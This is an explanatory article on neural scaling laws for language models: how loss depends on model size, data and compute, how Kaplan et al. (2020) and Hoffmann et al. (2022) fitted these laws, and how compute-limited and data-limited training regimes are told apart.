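# Compute-limited and data-limited regimes in neural scaling laws, and how each is identified

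## Loss, model size, data and compute, and what it means for one of them to be the limit

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used for training. Developers use them to plan a large run from a series of smaller ones, and forecasters use them to project how far models will improve. One of the three quantities may be the limit, in which case increasing the others reduces the error only slightly. A forecast that extrapolates compute alone will therefore be wrong if data is the limit.

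### Language models and their loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. In WebText2, the collection of web pages used for training in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a word averages about 1.4 tokens. The model computes its probabilities using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. Training this way on vast amounts of text is called pretraining (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

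The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.61 if it was one in a hundred. A model's loss L is the average over many tokens, measured in nats. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L, as Chang explains in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of 7.4, the same uncertainty as an even choice among about seven tokens.

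The relevant loss is measured on held-out data, meaning text that the model did not train on. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) warn that test sentences which leak into the training set make the probabilities look too high, and that only a trial in an application shows whether a better language model helps with the task at hand. Loss is a convenient substitute for such trials and apparently a good one, at least for small models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of up to 600 million parameters on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text. Benchmark results plotted against held-out loss followed a single curve for all three kinds of text. Losses are comparable only between models that share a test set and a tokenizer, because splitting text into tokens differently rescales the loss.

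### Steps, epochs and overfitting

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and an optimizer slightly adjusts the parameters. D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats, and equals the batch size in tokens times the number of steps. U is the number of distinct tokens in the training set. One full pass over that set is an epoch, so the number of epochs is D/U. The default run of Kaplan and colleagues took 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, which makes D about 131 billion. Their training set held about 22 billion tokens, so the run lasted about six epochs.

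A model that sees the same text repeatedly starts to learn quirks specific to that text as well as patterns that hold elsewhere. Its training loss keeps falling while its held-out loss levels off and then rises, which is called overfitting. The simplest defence is early stopping, which means ending the run when the held-out loss stops improving. Kaplan and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on data subsets of different sizes. The held-out loss typically followed the curve of a run with unrestricted data up to some point, then diverged from it. On the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens, an epoch lasted only 40 steps and overfitting began very early.

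In a single pass over the data, every batch is new to the model, so the training loss is a fair estimate of the held-out loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore analysed the smoothed training loss directly.

### Power laws and the loss that remains

In a power law, one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed exponent. For loss and data the usual form is

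L = E + B / D^β

where B and β are constants that researchers fit to their runs. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of data, parameters or compute removes. It exists because text is not fully predictable: many sentences could go on in several reasonable ways, and even a perfect model can only assign each its proper probability.

Subtracting E from both sides and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log B − β log D. Plotting the reducible loss, L − E, against D on log-log axes therefore gives a straight line with slope −β. The raw loss L curves on the same axes, flattening as it approaches E.

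This effect is large in the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, where E = 1.69, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a model large enough that its size adds nothing to the loss, these constants give a loss of 2.93 nats at 1 billion tokens, 2.34 at 10 billion, 2.03 at 100 billion and 1.87 at 1 trillion. Each tenfold increase in data removes 48% of the reducible loss, but the total loss falls by 20%, then 13%, then 8%. Someone who drew a straight line between each pair of neighbouring points on a log-log plot of total loss would estimate exponents of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, even though β is 0.28 throughout.

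Researchers estimate E by fitting it along with the other constants, and the runs that would determine it precisely are too large to perform. Qin and colleagues estimated it at 1.35 on a different corpus, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6. Kaplan and colleagues left E out of their formulas because their models showed no sign of approaching it, but they noted that the trends had to level off eventually.

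### Why training compute is about 6ND

Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. These operations are additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. A short calculation gives a good estimate of C for a dense transformer, the standard architecture, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

The model computes its prediction in the forward pass, nearly all of which is matrix multiplication. The hardware multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* follows the convention of chip specifications and counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N operations per token.

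The backward pass works out how to change the parameters, and it needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass. One gives the gradient for the layer's own parameters, which the optimizer uses for the update. The other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the earlier layers need for their own calculation. Each product costs another 2N per token, as JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows, so the backward pass comes to 4N and the whole to 6N. Over D tokens,

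C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6ND estimate leaves out the attention compute that grows with context length. Kaplan and colleagues judged this part small as long as the model's width is well above one twelfth of the context length. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. For their Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

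Papers differ on what N includes. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, because their trends were cleaner without them. Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. Embeddings are a small share of the parameters in large models but not in small ones. With the vocabulary of Kaplan and colleagues, a transformer of 12 layers and width 768 has about 85 million parameters without the embeddings and 124 million with them.

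The model size N and the number of tokens D therefore determine the compute, so an experimenter cannot set all three independently. "More compute" means a larger model, more tokens processed, or both.

### A test for the limiting resource

The limiting resource is the one for which a given percentage increase lowers the loss most while the others stay fixed. Percentage increases allow a fair comparison because parameters and tokens have no common unit. They also add equal compute, since under C ≈ 6ND, 1% more of either adds 1% to the compute.

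A law with three terms shows how the test works. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

in which the middle term is the penalty for a finite model and the last the penalty for finite training. Raising N by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.01 × αA/N^α, and raising D by 1% lowers it by about 0.01 × βB/D^β. With their constants (A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, the rest as above), a model of 1 billion parameters, embeddings included, behaves as follows. Gains are in thousandths of a nat.

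| Tokens processed (D) | Tokens per parameter | Loss (nats) | Gain from 1% more parameters | Gain from 1% more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 3.28 | 1.20 | 3.45 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 2.69 | 1.20 | 1.81 |
| 44 billion | 44 | 2.47 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 100 billion | 100 | 2.39 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 2.22 | 1.20 | 0.50 |

Below 44 billion tokens, the model gains more from extra tokens, and above that, more from extra parameters. The change is gradual. At 100 billion tokens, model size is the limit by this test, but extra tokens still reduce the loss four fifths as much as extra parameters do. At the boundary, no other split of the same compute C between parameters and tokens would give a lower loss. The location of the boundary depends heavily on the fit, and another method in the same paper gives 20 billion tokens for a model of this size.

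The switch is gradual because the formula adds the two penalties. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) uses their maximum instead, so the loss depends only on the larger one. Under that law, adding tokens does not reduce the loss until the model is large enough. Both formulas give the same exponent for how the best model size grows with compute, so measuring that exponent cannot show whether the switch is sharp or gradual.

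Compute and distinct data can also be the limit once the free choices are N, U and C. A run is compute-limited if the stock of text is larger than the budget can process. More compute then lowers the loss, but more text changes nothing because the run never reaches it. A run is data-limited if the stock is fixed and the run has already passed over it many times, so that further compute barely lowers the loss but new text lowers it considerably. A run is model-limited if N is fixed and further tokens, even fresh ones, barely lower the loss. In the example above, the loss of the 1-billion-parameter model can never fall below 2.04 nats. Qin and colleagues use the same three categories, which they call compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound, but place the borders where a resource has stopped helping altogether.

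Whether a model is "limited by its size" depends on what stays fixed as the size increases, so any such claim should specify it. In the earlier run with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, 1% more parameters lowers the loss by 1.20 thousandths of a nat if D stays fixed. If C stays fixed instead, the larger model trains on 1% fewer tokens, and the loss falls by only 0.24 thousandths. If fresh text is plentiful, 1% more compute at the same model size lowers the loss by 0.95 thousandths. Since this is more than the 0.24 gained by enlarging the model at fixed C, the run is compute-limited, and it stays so until about 520 billion tokens.

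*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely train deployed models at the compute-optimal ratio, because they also consider the cost of running the model and so prefer smaller models trained on more tokens. This choice puts their models nearer the model-limited end.

### Two meanings of "data-limited"

The term "data-limited" covers two situations that need different remedies. In the first, too few distinct tokens exist (U is small), and the remedy is new text or a method that learns more from the existing text. Only this situation is a data limit in the strict sense. In the second, the model has processed too few tokens for its size (D is small), because compute was short or too much of it went into parameters. Such a model is undertrained, and the remedy is more compute, or a smaller model trained with the same compute, provided unused text remains.

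The literature often conflates the amount of data available with the amount processed in training. *Effective Frontiers* calls a derivation "data-limited" even though it assumes a single epoch and a fixed compute budget, which make compute the scarce resource. Kaplan and colleagues define D as dataset size but later set it equal to batch size times steps, which is the number of tokens processed. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their data term to both a finite number of optimisation steps and a finite sample of text.

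An experiment that makes only one pass over its data cannot separate these causes. Each run's training set is exactly the text it processed, so D and U are equal in every run, and any formula in D fits equally well with U in its place. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the classical laws in general, which do not distinguish a budget of fresh tokens from an equal budget of repeated ones.

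The ambiguity matters only when someone uses the law to predict a run that repeats data. Single-pass runs cannot resolve it, because the number of tokens processed equals the number of distinct tokens. Suppose a model of 1 billion parameters makes four passes over 10 billion distinct tokens. The constants above predict a loss of 2.49 nats if the data term depends on tokens processed, but 2.69 if it depends on distinct tokens, the same as for a single pass.

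To separate D from U, an experimenter has to either train for more epochs on a fixed set of text or shrink the set while keeping the number of processed tokens the same. Qin and colleagues did this on a grid, with 30 million to 30 billion distinct tokens and up to 120 billion additional repeated or paraphrased tokens. Even single-pass studies can include some repetition. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, fewer than its whole corpus contained, but the mixture drew so heavily on Wikipedia that training covered that part 3.4 times.

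## The three separate limits measured in 2020

The percentage test requires a formula for how the loss responds to each resource. To find it, an experimenter has to make that resource scarce while keeping the others ample. Kaplan and colleagues did this in 2020 for model size, data and compute. Two earlier papers had done it for model size and data.

### Model size and data before 2020

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took subsets of each training set, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the model size with the lowest validation error on each subset. They divided the curve of error against data into three regions. In the small-data region, the model does no better than guessing, which happened to their image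 classifiers with fewer than about 25 images per class. In the power-law region, the error falls along a straight line on log-log axes, and in the irreducible region it stops falling. None of their real applications had reached this last region, which they confirmed only on toy problems.

For models that predict the next word, the exponent was about 0.066. At that exponent, halving the loss takes about 36,000 times as much text. Two quite different network designs gave almost the same exponent, and a better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

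When Hestness and colleagues kept the model size fixed, the curve flattened once the data exceeded the model's capacity. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. These are model limits as defined above. Hestness and colleagues also use "compute-limited" in a practical sense, for applications whose largest runs exhausted the memory of the graphics processors or took up to six weeks, but they give no scaling law for compute.

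Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data together on a grid. For text they used up to 100 million words and models of up to 41 million parameters, then shrank the data by factors of up to 32 and the models by factors of up to 4,096. For a given dataset, larger models reduced the error until it levelled off at a height that depended on the amount of data. For a given model, more data reduced the error until it levelled off at a height that depended on the size of the model. The formula they fitted has the sum

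a / U^α + b / N^β + c

at its core, the same additive form that Hoffmann and colleagues used three years later. A further factor handles very small models and datasets, whose error is close to that of guessing. The authors fitted the formula to small configurations on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and predicted the loss of larger ones with an average error of 0.5%.

The formula also gives the largest model worth training on a fixed dataset. Once b/N^β falls to, say, a tenth of the data term, a larger model can reduce the error only slightly. The model size at which this happens grows as U^(α/β). The grid has no separate axis for compute. In the image experiments, every run on a given dataset lasted a fixed number of epochs (90 for ImageNet), so the number of images processed rose in proportion to the number of distinct images.

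### One scarce resource at a time

Kaplan and colleagues added the missing axis. Their N excludes embedding parameters, as do all model sizes from their fits below. They fitted a separate power law for each resource:

| Scarce resource | What they varied | What they did about the other resources | Exponent | Fall in loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | N from 768 to 1.5 billion | Trained near to convergence on 22 billion tokens | 0.076 | 5.1% |
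| Distinct data | U from about 22 million tokens upwards | Used one large model and stopped when test loss stopped falling | 0.095 | 6.4% |
| Compute | Training compute, adjusted for batch size | Picked the best model size at each budget, with ample data | 0.050 | 3.4% |

For the first law, they trained each model until further steps hardly lowered its loss. They saw no overfitting, except possibly in the very largest models, so neither training time nor data was holding the loss up. The losses followed

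L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

The parameter count N can represent a model only if the model's shape has little effect on the loss. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" tested this by varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold at a fixed N, which changed the loss by only a few percent.

The data law came from one model with 36 layers and a width of 1,280, or about 708 million parameters. They trained it on subsets of WebText2 and ended each run when the test loss stopped decreasing. Early stopping removes training time as a constraint, because every run makes as many passes over its subset as are useful. The result was

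L(U) = (5.4 × 10^13 / U)^0.095

This law appears in the paper as L(D), but D here is the size of the training set not counting repeats, which is U.

The data law can describe this model only while the amount of text, rather than the number of parameters, limits its loss. According to L(N), a model of 708 million parameters cannot get below about 2.44 nats. L(U) reaches that value at about 4.5 billion tokens, so the straight line cannot continue much further for this model. Kaplan and colleagues report that the data trend spans a little over two orders of magnitude, compared with six for model size and eight for compute. The data law therefore has the narrowest empirical support of the three, and their best-known extrapolation depends on it.

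For the compute law they scanned the learning curves of all their models and took, at each budget, the model with the lowest loss. The text was ample, so the curve shows the effect of compute alone, given the best choice of N. At the fixed default batch size the exponent was 0.057. After an adjustment for batch size it was 0.050, and the law became

L(C_min) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C_min)^0.050

where C_min is the adjusted compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

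These three formulas have no term for irreducible loss, E, so their exponents are slopes of the total loss and are not comparable with exponents from formulas that include E. The data exponent of 0.095 is comparable with the total-loss slope of 0.10 between 1 and 10 billion tokens in the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, not with that fit's β of 0.28.

### Why the compute law needs an adjustment for batch size

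Two training runs of the same model can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute because one used a wasteful batch size. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much compute is wasted. The optimizer estimates from each batch which way to move the parameters. In a small batch this estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each step about twice as useful without using more compute overall. In a very large batch the estimate is already accurate, so doubling the batch doubles the compute per step and saves almost no steps.

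Let S be the number of steps a run takes to reach a given loss and D the number of tokens it processes on the way. Each has a minimum: S_min with enormous batches and D_min with tiny ones. McCandlish and colleagues derived the relation

(S / S_min − 1) × (D / D_min − 1) = 1

and it matched full training runs well. The critical batch size is D_min / S_min. A run at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of tokens, a reasonable compromise between time and compute.

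For their transformers, Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depends on the loss and not directly on the model size. It is about 2 × 10^8 / L^4.76 tokens, which comes to 270,000 at a loss of 4 nats and 1.1 million at 3 nats. Their default batch of 524,288 tokens was thus too large for the early, high-loss part of training. They estimated the compute each run would have needed with a very small batch as

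C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit)

where B is the batch size used and B_crit the critical one. At 4 nats C_min is about a third of C, and at 3 nats about two thirds. The small budgets, which end at high losses, receive the largest correction. This makes the line of loss against compute less steep and explains the change from 0.057 to 0.050.

### Finite data, ample training: the joint law

The separate laws for model size and data each describe an extreme case. For the cases in between, Kaplan and colleagues proposed a formula with both:

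L(N, U) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + U_c / U ]^α_D

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" bases this formula on three principles. First, changing the vocabulary or tokenizer multiplies all losses by some factor, which the formula must be able to absorb by rescaling N_c and U_c. Second, the formula must reduce to L(N) with unlimited data and to L(U) with an unlimited model. Third, for large datasets, the damage from finite data should shrink in proportion to 1/U, because overfitting comes from sampling variance, which falls as 1/U. The third principle, which the paper describes as speculative, is why N has an inner exponent and U does not.

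They trained models of many sizes on subsets of many sizes, with early stopping and 10% dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. The best fit was α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and U_c = 1.8 × 10^13. It was excellent except on the smallest subset. These constants give the following losses in nats:

| Model size (N) | U = 100 million | U = 1 billion | U = 22 billion | U unlimited |
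|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.65 | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| 100 million | 3.51 | 2.96 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| 1 billion | 3.48 | 2.79 | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| Unlimited | 3.48 | 2.74 | 2.00 | |

The loss levels off along each row and column. With 100 million distinct tokens, the limit is data, because a model of 1 billion parameters already reaches the lowest loss the formula allows for that much text and a larger one would do no better. A model of 10 million parameters reaches a model limit, where 22 billion tokens give the same loss as an unlimited supply.

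Between the plateaus, the percentage test locates the boundary. Raising N by 1% lowers the loss in proportion to α_N times the first term in the brackets, and raising U by 1% lowers it in proportion to α_D times the second. For 1 billion parameters, the two gains are equal at about 7 billion distinct tokens. With fewer distinct tokens, 1% more distinct text helps more than 1% more parameters, provided the run can repeat its text for as long as repetition is useful.

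Kaplan and colleagues measured overfitting as the relative increase in loss caused by finite data, L(N, U) / L(N, ∞) − 1. In their formula this quantity depends on N and U only through the ratio N^0.74 / U, and the measured values did fall on one curve when plotted against it. A model 8 times as large therefore needs only about 5 times as much text to keep the penalty the same. Runs that differ only in their random starting point differed in loss by roughly 0.02, so the authors took a penalty of about 2% as negligible. That gives the rule

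U ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

For a model with 1 billion parameters, N^0.74 is about 4.6 million, and the rule requires about 23 billion distinct tokens. WebText2 held 22 billion, so models up to about this size trained on it with minimal overfitting, while the largest overfit slightly.

The result of 23 tokens per parameter is close to the 2022 compute-optimal figure of about 20 only by coincidence. The 2020 rule gives the number of distinct tokens needed for a model trained close to convergence, while the 2022 figure counts the tokens processed by a model trained within a fixed compute budget. The ratio in the 2020 rule also changes with model size. A model with a trillion parameters needs 3.8 trillion distinct tokens, which is under 4 per parameter.

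Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite curvature in their word-level experiments, where the best model size grew as U^0.69, so data had to grow faster than the model. The disagreement may arise because the two groups measured different things. Hestness and colleagues removed most of the usual safeguards against overfitting and looked for the model size that best fitted each dataset. Kaplan and colleagues used dropout and early stopping, expecting that a larger model would then never do worse, and determined how much text was needed to keep the overfitting penalty constant. They did not tune the dropout rate for each dataset and warned that better safeguards could change their results, so their data law describes results from one training method.

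### Ample data, finite training: the law for steps

The other joint law in the paper covers a run with unlimited fresh text that ends after a limited number of steps:

L(N, S_min) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S_min)^0.76

Here N_c is 6.5 × 10^13, and S_min is the number of training steps, adjusted to a very large batch. The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained indefinitely. The second is the loss added by stopping earlier, which falls from 0.31 nats at 10,000 adjusted steps to 0.05 at 100,000.

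Both joint laws include model size. The data-limited law, L(N, U), applies when text is finite and training continues for as long as it helps. The compute-limited law, L(N, S_min), applies when text is unlimited and training is finite. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters is trained on 10 billion tokens. If those tokens are all the text there is and can be repeated freely, L(N, U) gives a loss of 2.42 nats. If they are a single pass through part of a much larger stock, at the critical batch size, L(N, S_min) gives about 2.94. The token count alone therefore leaves the predicted loss uncertain by about half a nat. This gap is probably too wide, because the second law was fitted to points in the middle of long runs, and a run planned to be short would have reached a lower loss.

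The two laws together also indicate when a run on a fixed dataset passes from one regime to the other. Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that the run's held-out loss leaves the curve for unlimited data when the remaining penalty for too few steps is about as large as the eventual penalty for finite data. This gives a lower bound on the step at which to stop:

S_stop ≥ 2,100 / [ L(N, U) − L(N, ∞) ]^(1/0.76)

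For 1 billion parameters and 1 billion distinct tokens, the term in brackets is 0.48 nats and the bound is about 5,600 adjusted steps. At the default batch size, this is about 21,600 actual steps, or 11 passes over the text. More compute helps until roughly that point, after which only new text or a better method does. The estimate is rough, and the true stopping point comes later, because the loss falls more slowly on repeated text than assumed in the derivation.

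### Dividing a budget between size and tokens

The law for steps determines the best model size for a given amount of compute. At a fixed budget, a 1% larger model trains for 1% fewer steps. The larger size lowers the first term by 0.077%, and the reduction in steps raises the second by 0.76%. At the best size these changes cancel, so the second term is about a tenth of the first. Compute-efficient training therefore stops while the loss is about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach.

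From this condition the growth rates follow:

1. The steps term stays a fixed fraction of the model term, so N^−0.077 and S^−0.76 shrink together. The number of steps S then grows only as N^0.10.
2. The critical batch size grows as L^−4.76. Since the loss falls as N^−0.077, the batch grows as N^0.37.
3. Compute is 6 × N × batch × steps, so it grows as N^1.47.

Inverting the last relation gives N ∝ C^0.68. The paper reports this prediction as C^0.71, and the difference comes from rounding. Kaplan and colleagues also measured the best model size directly at each compute budget and found N ∝ C^0.73. Because D = C / (6N), the number of tokens processed, D, grows as C^0.27.

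With ten times the compute, the best allocation is a model about 5 times larger, trained on about twice as many tokens. Almost all of the extra tokens go into larger batches, and the number of steps hardly changes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* calculates that this allocation reaches the same loss as the common practice of training to within 2% of convergence, with 2.7 times as many parameters and 65% less compute. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

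*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan et al., 2020) seemed to confirm this, finding that the best model size also grows as compute to the power of about 0.7 for images, video and mathematics. Later work put the exponent for language at about 0.5. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) lists the choice of equation, the training set-up and the optimisation method among the things that can change a fitted law.

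### The crossing of the compute law and the data law

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their results could not all hold at larger scale. In compute-efficient training that never repeats text, the number of tokens used grows with compute C as C^0.27. Keeping the overfitting penalty constant would require it to grow with model size N as N^0.74, which is equivalent to C^0.54. They inferred that compute-efficient training would eventually overfit even without reusing data.

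That inference needs some care, since a model cannot overfit in the ordinary sense while every batch is new. By the paper's constants, compute-efficient runs already use fewer tokens than the 2% rule requires at budgets of a few petaflop/s-days, simply because they stop early. The main difficulty is that the compute law eventually conflicts with the data law, L(U). L(U) is the loss a large model reaches when it can repeat U tokens as often as is useful. One pass over the same tokens cannot do better, so L(U) is a lower bound on the loss of every single-pass run. On the compute-efficient path, this bound falls as C^(−0.095 × 0.27), or about C^−0.026, while the compute law falls faster, as C^−0.050. The two curves must therefore cross, and beyond that point the compute law predicts losses below the bound.

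*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* puts the crossing at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats, with a possible error of a factor of ten in either direction. Recomputing the crossing from the paper's constants shows how imprecise the estimate is, because the paper gives two versions of both formulas involved. The tokens used by a compute-efficient run are 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 in an appendix and 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 in the main text, with C in adjusted petaflop/s-days. The data law is fitted once on its own and once as part of the joint law.

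| Exponent of the data law | Tokens used at budget C | Crossing (petaflop/s-days) | Crossing (FLOP) | Tokens at the crossing | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 | 1.1 × 10^4 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.25 trillion | 1.67 |
| 0.095 | 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 9 × 10^24 | 0.8 trillion | 1.49 |
| 0.103 | 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26 | 3.3 × 10^6 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.0 trillion | 1.26 |

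The compute at the crossing varies by a factor of 300, although every constant comes from the same paper. The two lines have nearly the same slope, so a slight shift in either moves the crossing a long way. Doubling the tokens lowers the floor by only 6%, yet this accounts for most of the tenfold difference between the first two rows. The extrapolation is also long, since the crossing lies at hundreds of billions of tokens or more and the model behind the data law could match that law only up to about 4.5 billion.

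Kaplan and colleagues' cautious interpretation was that the laws break down at the crossing or earlier. They also conjectured that a transformer at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, so its loss of 1.7 nats would estimate the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted an irreducible loss of 1.69, but this isn't evidence for the conjecture because they used different text and a different tokenizer. The recomputed values, from 1.26 to 1.67 nats, weaken the conjecture further.

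Henighan and colleagues found the same inconsistency in models of small images and offered an explanation that does not involve the limits of language. They plotted the learning curves of models of different sizes against the floor L(U). All the curves lay above it, because one pass is too short for the optimizer to extract everything from the data, but larger models came closer. They suggested that the compute law is steep because it combines the gains from more tokens and from better use of each token. The second gain would end when the curves reached the floor. The compute-optimal frontier would then bend to follow the shallower data law, and a second epoch would bring no benefit. They presented this as a plausible hypothesis and had not tested it. They also showed that a 5% change in the exponent for the best model size moves the crossing for images a long way.

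The blog post *the scaling inconsistency* described the change as a switch to a trend in which dataset size, rather than model size, is the active constraint. This is accurate only in the looser of the two senses of "data-limited". A run at the crossing has few tokens only because the recipe allots it few, and unused text may still be plentiful. The crossing is therefore a reason to doubt the recipe D ∝ C^0.27, but it provides little information about when the world's text will run out.

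### Recent runs against the predicted crossing

Developers have since passed the compute at which the laws were predicted to conflict. Chinchilla (2022) used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the lowest of the three estimates. xAI's Grok-3 (February 2025) was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP, and it exceeded the two lower estimates. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (5.8 million petaflop/s-days), which exceeds all three. Such totals are uncertain. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as speculative, and some totals may include training stages other than the next-token prediction that the 2020 laws describe.

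The crossing applies only to runs that follow the 2020 recipe, so passing these values does not show that the runs were data-limited. For Chinchilla's compute, the recipe gives about 490 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used a seventh of the parameters and nearly eight times as many tokens. For Grok 4's compute, the recipe gives almost 70 trillion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, fewer tokens than Chinchilla had processed in 2022. With that many tokens, the lowest loss possible under the data law is 1.45 nats, while the compute law predicts 1.26.

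At least one of the 2020 laws must therefore fail before this scale. We can't identify which one from the size of recent runs, because that would require a run on the 2020 recipe, with loss measured on WebText2 using the same tokenizer. Developers have since changed the recipe to train on many more tokens, which makes the loss floor much lower under the same data law.

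## The compute-optimal frontier: dividing a budget between model size and tokens

For two years after the 2020 laws appeared, developers put most of their additional compute into larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher (2021) had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG (2022), from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested whether smaller models trained on more text would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. They trained more than 400 models, in 50 sizes from 44 million to 16 billion parameters (embeddings included), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. No run used a full epoch of the available text, so the experiments were compute-limited.

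### Matching the learning rate to the length of the run

The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it during training along a cosine curve. The large early steps make fast progress, and the small late steps let the loss settle. A run that stops halfway through its schedule therefore ends with a higher loss than a run of the same length that completes its schedule.

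Kaplan and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for all their models and took the losses of short runs from the middle of long ones. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look worse than they are. The bias is largest at small budgets, where it favours small models trained for longer. As a result, the estimated best model size starts too low and grows too fast with compute.

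*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that a learning-rate schedule more than 25% longer than the run noticeably raised the final loss, so it matched each schedule to the length of its run. It also used larger models, most with over 500 million parameters, while many in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had under 100 million. Model size matters here because the frontier curves slightly on log-log axes, so a straight line fitted to small models overstates the best size at large budgets.

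### Three estimates of the best model size

The first method takes the lower envelope of the training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, using four schedule lengths for each size, the longest 16 times the shortest. After smoothing each curve of loss against compute, they found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. Every selected point came from the last 15% of a run, which confirms that the loss partway through a long run is a poor estimate of the final loss of a shorter one. Power laws fitted to these points gave N ∝ C^0.50 and D ∝ C^0.50.

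The second method, IsoFLOP profiles, fixes nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trains models of many sizes at each, choosing the number of tokens so that every run uses exactly its budget. Plotted against model size, the final losses at each budget form a valley. The lowest point of a parabola fitted to each valley gives the best model size for that budget. A power law fitted through the nine minima gave exponents of 0.49 for model size N and 0.51 for tokens D. Repeating the procedure with four budgets on other datasets gave an exponent for N of 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on GitHub code.

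The third method fits the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of all the runs at once. The fitting procedure gives little weight to points far from the curve, and it treated many low-compute runs as outliers. The resulting constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) imply exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

| Method | Exponent for N | 10th to 90th percentile | Exponent for D | Best tokens for 67 billion parameters | Best tokens for 1 trillion parameters |
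|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 0.50 | 1.5 trillion | 21 trillion |
| IsoFLOP profiles | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 0.51 | 1.7 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Parametric fit | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 0.54 | 4.1 trillion | 94 trillion |

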